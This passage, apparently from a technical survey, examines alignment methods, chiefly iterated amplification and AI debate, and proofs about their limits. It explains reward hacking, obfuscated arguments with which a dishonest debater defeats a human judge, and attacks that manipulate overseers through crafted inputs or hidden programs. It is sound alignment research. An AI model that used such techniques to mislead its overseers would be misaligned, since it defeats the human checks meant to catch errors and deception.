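In the published version, Nayebi (2026) concludes that reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. The conclusion does not hold for every task with a huge number of inputs. For example, H can correct the answer to any question about permanents after sampling a tiny share of matrices, because H also uses the structure of the problem.

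### What the bound means for IDA

Nayebi's table of earlier frameworks lists iterated amplification as handling approximate agreement, limited computing power and noise, but not several objectives or more than two agents. With one objective and two agents (M = 1, N = 2), the general bound is on the order of log(1/ε), or about six bits in the example above. In the 2018 experiments, H answered thousands of questions for every task, so a six-bit bound had no practical effect.

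We could instead count every question as a separate objective, which makes M huge. The bound would then apply if the answers were unrelated, but in IDA they are usually related because the same H produces all of them by the same rules. In the linear shuffle example, the model learned the right answer for each of 2¹⁰⁰ starting positions from fewer than 20,000 calls. If those answers had been unrelated, communicating them would have taken at least 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

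The bound therefore matters when agreement is required on a very long list of unrelated values, whatever the training method. A million unrelated values at six bits each come to only 750 kilobytes, roughly the text of a long novel. The total becomes prohibitive when the number of values grows exponentially, for example if every state of the world has its own value. Nayebi's recommendation to agree on a small set of values is sensible for such cases, but the theorem does not show that an IDA loop with a competent overseer must fail.

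### Theorems against certification

Several papers from 2026 argue that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a checker that must decide whether a system behaves correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. The checker is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no checker can have all three properties, although any two are possible.

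Part of the argument uses known results about computation. Checking a standard kind of neural network is NP-hard, so a sound and complete checker cannot be fast if P and NP differ. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can always decide correctly whether another program's behaviour has a given property. Agarwal notes that this result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed memory and precision.

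The rest of the argument is that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is larger than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output except on inputs between those two numbers, so a checker that never tries an input there cannot tell them apart. But under Agarwal's definition, the checker receives the whole system, including θ, and could read θ directly. This part of the argument therefore works only for a checker that cannot look inside the system, whereas IDA's developers can inspect the weights of their models.

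Agarwal never discusses IDA, and the theorem does not depend on how a system was trained. The theorem's complete checker must approve every aligned system that anyone could build, whereas an IDA developer needs a proof for only one model and can choose a design that makes the proof easy. For example, checking the 100 answers stored in the linear-shuffle model certifies it for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) has the same requirement in its title. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which cites Agarwal, says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

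*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) comes closest to IDA because it considers chains of AI overseers. According to the paper, an overseer weaker than the system it supervises is inadequate. An equally powerful overseer can rewrite itself, and nobody can verify in general that such a system will keep working correctly. Adding another overseer doesn't solve this, because the same problem applies to the new one.

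The argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee just because one AI supervises another, but it does not cover every chain of supervision. In the proof for the permanent, H is weaker than the models it tests, but the chain of tests starts with answers that H can read directly, and the models do not rewrite themselves after passing. A developer who wants to extend this to a human overseer has to find tests that work for the particular questions. This is difficult, but the general theorem does not rule out such tests.

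## Knowledge that cannot be broken into checkable steps

Every positive result so far depends on an H that can reduce hard questions to easy ones by correct rules. But people and trained networks have much knowledge that nobody has derived step by step. A native speaker can hear that a translation is wrong without being able to name the rule it breaks. If much of the knowledge in powerful systems is like this, IDA will either fail to capture it or have to use it unchecked. Nobody has proved that this is a general barrier, though parts of the problem are precise enough to analyse.

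### A prize for dealbreakers

In 2018 Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He wanted entries that raised a problem, explored plausible responses and showed that the natural fixes systematically fail. He did not expect a mathematical proof to convince anyone on its own, because there is too much freedom in choosing the definitions. He paid $5,000 to Wei Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois and $2,000 to William Saunders, who had clearly explained a design constraint that would make people less optimistic.

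Dai's winning entry was about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. An attacker might manipulate H with a cleverly written text, so one version of IDA shows each copy of H only a small part of any question. H's answers to these small parts then have to reflect a willingness to help the user and accept correction. Suppose someone asks how to win an election, and one copy of H is asked only which of two slogans older voters will remember longer. The answer could be used to inform those voters or to deceive them, and H can't tell which. Larger pieces would show H more of the purpose but make H easier to manipulate. A commenter in the contest thread added that a system that works in such small pieces may also be less capable than one that does not.

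Langlois criticized the same version on different grounds. Its purpose is security amplification, making it harder to find inputs on which the system misbehaves. Langlois argued that even if no single copy of H reads enough to be at risk, the copies together can still run any program, for example by storing a Turing machine's tape in one message and the position of its head in another. A system flexible enough to answer general questions would then probably run a program hidden in its input, and running an attacker's program is rarely the correct behavior. In a similar hacking technique, an attacker who cannot add code to a computer takes control of it by choosing the order in which existing pieces of code run. Saunders added that small pieces make it harder for the system as a whole to detect an attack.

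The clerk in Hubinger's proofs, who simulates a Turing machine one step at a time, is an overseer of this kind, so the danger is real for some overseers. To establish a barrier, someone would have to prove that every sufficiently capable H has inputs that make it act like this clerk.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the related objection that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. He used John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling symbols, so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The person could not use the room to order the food they like, because they do not know what the symbols mean.

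Yudkowsky then proposed a test case in which many agents know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asked how they could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. If they do it by blindly executing an algorithm that handles the calculus, their good intentions have no influence on what the algorithm does.

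Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but said that his argument does not assume they do. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever plan gets the highest rating. He would start with weak agents that do no such search, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing a harmful search, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

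Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build one without already having a very powerful AI. Christiano, who did not rely on perfect imitation, hoped that an amplified overseer with access to a weaker model's internal workings could detect such side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a model would fail. He said that proving either impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

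Yudkowsky is right about the logic, and the clerk is a counterexample to any theorem that assumes only that the parts are aligned. In his reply, Christiano adds the missing premise that no step introduces harmful optimization. Nobody has yet defined that premise precisely enough to prove or refute it.

### What a network learns from data

Christiano later described a broader form of the problem, which he called inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also outputs it. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next. A model may predict her words by representing her thoughts, but nobody can check a description of those thoughts, and training the model to predict her words does not reward it for producing one.

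It is easy to prove that IDA falls short in one extreme case. Suppose that coin tosses determined the right answers, and that H has no record of the tosses and cannot look one up. An IDA model then gets half of the answers right however long it trains, while a model trained on a record of the tosses can get all of them right. Giving H the record removes this gap. The harder case is when H has all the data but cannot find or express the pattern a network has learned from it.

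An exchange in the contest thread shows how this can happen. The task is to find a bit string s that passes a test F(s, t) for a given t. Suppose the model finds 20-bit strings quickly because it has learned that the first bit of s nearly always shows whether t has an odd number of 1s. H now needs a 21-bit string, so H asks for one that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1. These requests fix the only bit the model can predict, and each search may take about a million tries. Another participant suggested that H first ask which search is more likely to succeed, as Go programs do when they rate positions. That would recover the rule here. But the model might instead have learned an unfamiliar algorithm that turns t into good guesses, and H would not know to ask for it.

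Developers could try to train the model to report what it has learned. But a policy of giving whichever answer the trainers will rate highest also passes every test they can run, and it may be simpler than a policy of translating the model's internal knowledge into words. Christiano expected that amplification would never produce some of this knowledge, so the distilled model would never learn it. He therefore thought amplification was unlikely to be a complete solution, although he still considered it the best concrete strategy available.

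### A flaw that nobody can find

The most precise version of the problem comes from work on debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides who wins. In a recursive debate, one side splits its claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to settle. If both sides have unlimited computing power, honest play wins for every problem in PSPACE.

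In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in this way, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a small example in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A, B and C be three unrelated statements, each as likely to be true as false as far as anyone knows. The dishonest debater makes four claims:

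1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, claims 3 and 4 imply "if A, then F", and so all four imply F. In logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

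| A | The other relevant statement | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

The debater can split every claim again in the same way. After 20 levels there are more than a million claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

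The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long and correct argument, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. This matters because honest arguments were also long. Some had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict.

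Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must be either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. In complexity terms, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions with a short proof that a randomized program can check, which rules out arguments of exponential length.

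### The same failure without an opponent

The logic example applies to amplification too. Suppose X must call each of the four claims true or false. Each claim is true 75% of the time, so a well-trained model calls all four true, and H wrongly concludes F. After 20 levels, X is wrong about fewer than one claim in a million, but H is still wrong every time. In this example, errors grow exactly as much as the worst-case bound allows.

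H could instead ask how likely each claim is if all the earlier ones are true. The correct replies are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, which multiply to 0, so H would reject F. But X can give the last reply only if it already knows that F is false, in which case the decomposition adds nothing to X's opinion.

IDA can arrive by accident at the kind of bad decomposition that a dishonest player in debate chooses deliberately. Barnes and Christiano illustrate debate with the number RSA-2048, a product of two large primes, and their example can be adapted to the loop. Let N be such a number, and suppose someone asks H whether N has a factor between 2 and its square root. H cuts the range in half, asks X about each half, and answers "yes" if either reply is "yes". When only one number is left, H divides N by it. The rules are correct and every chain ends after about a thousand questions, so a perfect loop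 gives the right answer.

A real loop would almost certainly give the wrong answer. Only one of about 10³⁰⁸ single numbers is a factor, so training will practically never include it, and X learns to answer "no". In the next round H combines two "no" replies into another "no", and this continues until the loop outputs that N is prime. The final model's answer differs from H's on one question in the whole range. A better learner would not help, because a correct model would let anyone find the factor with about a thousand calls, and factoring such numbers is believed to be hard for ordinary computers.

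A standard primality test quickly shows that N is not prime without finding a factor, so an H who used that test would have no trouble with the question. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this example would fool the judge of a real debate, since the two arguments look so different. For less familiar questions, H may not know which way of splitting leads to subquestions the model can answer. A reply under their post describes the equivalent problem for IDA this way, and adds that one cannot always tell a good tree of subquestions from a bad one without expanding the whole tree.

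The obfuscated arguments problem applies to amplification, but it is not a barrier for every H. The shuffle and linear-shuffle proofs avoid it because every subquestion is a smaller case that the model has already learned.

### Human judgement as a black box

Complexity theorists have since proved several theorems about when debate can work. To be useful for AI safety, these theorems have to allow for human judgement, which they treat as an oracle, as Guan and colleagues do. A theorem "relativizes" if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers are. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team thinks any result on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

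The requirement also matters for learned intuition. If a network can predict which tower of cards will fall but nobody can state the rule it uses, the network is itself a black box, and a proof that needs the rule will not apply to it.

The convergence proof for finite chains of subquestions meets the requirement. It assumes only that H gives the same reply in the same situation, so H may consult any fixed oracle. The repair method for the permanent does not meet the requirement, because it depends on the permanent being a polynomial.

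With two competing AIs, a judge can catch lies that would probably go unnoticed with one. Suppose the task is to determine whether an odd number of a million human judgements are "yes". A single AI could reverse the answer by lying about one judgement, and a judge who repeats 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of noticing. A second AI that knows the judgements can point to the false one, so the judge has to check only that one. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, more generally, no efficient method with a single AI works for every computation that consults an oracle.

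Chen and colleagues show that one AI is enough in two special cases. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and a single query suffices against a cheating AI with limited computing power. In the second, the computation is robust, as in Guan and colleagues' method, and ε is again the share of judgements that may be wrong. Here, later questions may depend on earlier answers, as H's subquestions often do. The AI first commits to its questions and answers at each level by sending a short checksum of them, so it cannot change them once the checking begins. The number of judgements the checker needs grows with the number of levels divided by ε.

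### Debate with the whole argument written out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out every step of the argument. The opponent names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

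Because human judgement varies, the researchers also prove a version in which the oracle answers at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one because she expects three quarters of raters to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with her estimate. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgements can change the final result. The constants make the published protocol impractical, since even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The version the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

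Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read. For a circuit with a million gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge reads 23 bits. They prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide. But their debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a flaw if there is one.

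Writing out the argument is the hard part for a real system. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the form an AI uses but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. Learned intuition is the obvious example. The debaters then have to choose which parts of the long form to explore, which brings back recursion and the danger of obfuscation.

### Debate with probabilities

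*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes Bob's role. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last bet.

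In the logic example, Bob can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, so an obfuscated argument earns her no reward.

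This creates a problem for honest arguments, because Bob can also express small doubts about many true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires stability. A way of combining subanswers is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, because one wrong subclaim is enough to ruin it. If a conclusion about a drug follows the majority of studies, and two thirds of them support the drug, ρ is about 4 regardless of the number of studies.

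Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable decomposition with d levels. Honest play then earns her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. So in equilibrium she answers almost all questions correctly. If the decomposition is unstable, the method remains safe because Bob can still defeat false arguments, but it becomes less useful because Alice may be unable to defend true ones.

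For example, if there are ten levels, each with a majority vote among three true subclaims, then ρ = 1.5 and training gets a useful signal about once in 58 debates. If the debaters picked subclaims at random in search of a single flaw, training would get a useful signal about once in 59,000 debates.

Bob's computation is a greater difficulty. The bound on his size is of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

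where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward a dishonest Alice might get.

The second factor, 2 to the power of 3q, limits each split to a few subclaims. In the example, with 1,000-bit questions and η at 1% of the honest reward, the bound is about 10¹⁶ operations, ignoring a constant factor, although the argument has only 59,049 smallest claims. Bob may need far fewer operations than this, but the bound guarantees savings only for much deeper arguments.

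The proof also does not show how to train Bob. He starts with equal probabilities. If some test would let Alice tell his estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test, then repeats the process. This takes few repetitions, so the finished Bob is small, but each repetition compares his estimates with the true answers, which takes exponential computation. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable Bob exists, but leaves open whether any efficient learner can find him. Similarly, a cipher can be small without being learnable. The paper's July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the original main theorem, which three of its authors traced to the definition of stability.

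### What an IDA loop could use

Stability does not depend on a second player. If X_i answers every subquestion with an error probability of at most ε_i, and H's way of combining the answers is ρ-stable, the definition gives

ε_{i+1} ≤ ρε_i + η,

where η is again the distillation error. In the earlier recurrence, the multiplier was the number of subanswers. For a majority among 100 studies, two thirds of them favourable, it falls from 100 to about 4. It is never below 1 unless the subanswers cannot affect the result at all, so H still needs some way to repair errors over many rounds.

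The guarantees of debate itself are harder to transfer:

| Result | What the second player does | What IDA can use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Points to a wrong step | Little, unless another model looks for flaws |
| Prover–estimator debate | Keeps false arguments from earning a reward | Stability, as a limit on error growth |
| Proofs with one AI | Nothing | Checks on robust amplified answers before training |

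A developer could add a second model that searches each amplified answer for mistakes. H makes only a few calls per answer, so the record is short and H's own steps would be easy to check. The subanswers would be harder to check, because the full argument behind them is spread over all the earlier rounds and is never written out. The second model would have to know which subanswer is wrong, and it doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated.

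Several of the open problems apply to IDA as much as to debate. In the prover–estimator work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether stability is necessary and which problems have stable decompositions. They suggest treating precise and uncertain claims separately, with computer-checked proofs for mathematics and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. They also want protocols that stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims. The 2023 paper leaves open how to design a method that needs neither a complete written argument nor unlimited computing power, and how to obtain guarantees that hold when the human oracle is wrong about some questions.
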